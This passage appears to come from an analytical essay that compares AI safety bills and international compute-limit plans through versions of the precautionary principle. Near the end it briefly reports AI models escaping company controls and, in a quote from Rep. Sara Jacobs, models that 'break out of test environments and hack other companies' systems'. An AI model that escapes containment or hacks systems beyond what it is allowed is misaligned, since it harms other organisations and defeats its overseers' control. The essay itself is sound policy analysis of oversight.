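Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest of the American measures, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could disempower humanity. Anyone who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". Even Stewart's prohibitory version of the precautionary principle allows an activity if its supporters prove it safe, but no evidence of safety would be enough under this ban. The definition is also broad enough that a court might apply it to AI already in use, which matches people at many cognitive tasks.

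The bill would separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government works, not on how dangerous AI is.

The paralysis objection applies most strongly to this bill. The bill doesn't contradict itself, because it forbids a technology rather than every risky step, but its summary mentions no harm that the ban might cause. In defense of the pause, the sponsors reasonably want to hold AI companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards. But those promises were conditional, so they don't justify a ban that would continue after the safeguards caught up.

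The sponsors also want international agreements, which could reduce the danger that a careless rival takes the lead. Two company leaders say they would welcome this, though neither has offered to stop alone. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a pause if other companies and countries also pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic is "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries do.

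Two other bills rely on approval and testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This resembles the licensing of medicines, which Sachs considers strong precaution that works. How much the law slows AI depends on the standard a developer has to meet to satisfy the regulator. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, acknowledges AI's "great opportunity" but argues that Congress already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves.

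The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use is an advantage if people could lose control of a model while it is still in the laboratory. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, much like the speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied.

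The draft divides the burden of proof. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Representative Celeste Maloy as saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. But the emergency power to stop a model is for "a serious and immediate danger", which the government would presumably have to identify. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the law would work better against visible emergencies than against the uncertain dangers that precaution is meant to address.

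Two draft bills avoid strong precaution. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defined acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is close to Sunstein's method, but the comparison requires the kind of probability he thinks nobody has. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government would also have to show a court that the risk was imminent.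 The imminence requirement is the demanding one, because any uncertainty would then favour release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

### Two international plans

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would regulate the computing power used to train AI models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone with more than about $500,000 worth of advanced chips (at 2025 prices) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make a small training run dangerous.

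Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous system, so the drafters deliberately chose a low limit. This is Stewart's margin-of-safety version of precaution. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the computing power the limit allows. People could keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risks of catastrophe, potentially for decades. Anyone who wanted to lift it would have to make the case for safety. Taken literally, "without these risks" is a standard that neither a developer nor the treaty itself could meet. The drafters partly escape the paralysis objection by listing the treaty's harms and arguing that racing ahead would be worse. But unless they state how small a risk is acceptable, no one can tell when the halt should end.

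The AI Futures Project proposed a more gradual approach in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, it would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and openly, sharing everything except the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, says the delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and to solve the problems it creates. These include job losses and concentrated power as well as loss of control.

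A target date is easier to negotiate than a safety standard, but it need not reflect the evidence. Waiting until 2040 would lead to more deaths for little benefit if researchers solved the main problems by 2032, and going ahead in 2040 would be reckless if they had not solved them by then. The plan makes most sense if governments treat 2040 as an estimate and revise it as they learn.

| Proposal | Form of precaution | Burden of proof | Trigger | Does the paralysis objection apply? |
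|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban, plus a pause | No proof of safety can lift the ban | Human-level ability at many tasks | Largely: the summary ignores the ban's own risks |
| MONITOR Act | Prior approval | On the developer | Release of an advanced model | Only if the standard is impossible to meet |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Testing and speed limits | On the developer, except in emergencies | Internal use, release or rapid growth | Little: officials can weigh both sides |
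| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Margin of safety | On whoever wants to resume | Computing power used in training | Partly: it sets no acceptable level of risk |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Delay to a target date | Shared: companies disclose, outsiders check | The pace of development | Little: development continues |

### Resilience and case-by-case rules

Many opponents of a slowdown support other protections against AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help if the risk of extinction is large and would still be worthwhile if it is negligible. They call this approach resilience, and it includes reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on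 those few, while wide access to good AI would let more people find and repair weaknesses.

This is a strong case for preparing against harms that society would survive, but it is weaker against extinction, since nobody would be left to recover. Sunstein similarly rejected Wildavsky's general principle of resilience because some systems cannot absorb a severe shock. Resilience could still prevent extinction by stopping a smaller disaster from growing, for example if hospitals contained an engineered virus early.

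The requirement that a policy be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible is harder to defend. A homeowner who applied it to fire insurance would never buy any. It is nearly the reverse of maximin, because it judges a policy by how well it performs if the danger doesn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slowing AI, unlike buying insurance, might increase the danger. That would be a good reason to reject a particular slowdown, but they would have to show that the slowdown was likely to have this effect. Resilience also takes time to build, and a slowdown could provide some of that time.

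The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects to regulating AI as a single hazard. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, protect established industries from competition and stifle innovation. It also argues that frameworks derived from the principle, such as the European Union's AI Act, suit older "big data" systems better than language models, and it recommends separate rules for specific applications. A medical regulator might then set the rules for a chatbot that gives medical advice, without limiting the model behind it.

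Rules for particular applications make sense where the harm comes from a recognisable use. They would not stop AI agents from escaping a company's controls before anyone had put the agents to use. If general-purpose models are hard to regulate because people can use them for almost anything, the applications that need rules will also be hard to list. AEI itself describes the approval of new medicines as an example of precaution. The SAFE AI Act would apply something similar to models, and Congress could still add rules for particular uses.

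### The innovation principle

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes a spectrum of views on AI, from strict precaution to an "innovation principle", whose supporters want "as little regulation as possible". A strong form of this principle has the same defect as strong precaution. A rule against anything that might obstruct innovation would forbid many safety laws, but it would also count against leaving a dangerous technology alone, because a disaster can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to American nuclear power.

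The economist Kim Kaivanto argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a safe technology or permitting a harmful one, and both weak principles require her to count the expected cost of each. She should give the technology a red light if wrongly blocking it would cost much less than wrongly permitting it, and a green light if it would cost much more. In between, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. The regulator might use a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of limited length and scale, to learn more about the costs.

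The amber light is option value applied to regulation. In the earlier example of a possibly harmful product, the amber range would run from about 0.5% to 9%. But this doesn't settle the dispute over AI, since supporters of a ban and supporters of the innovation principle would give very different estimates of the harm from each of the two mistakes.

A sandbox also has to contain the AI being tested. Representative Sara Jacobs, quoted by her office, complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Testing such an AI creates some of the danger that a red light would prevent. A regulator can reduce that danger by testing a weaker model first and limiting how much more capable the next one may be, which the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would allow.
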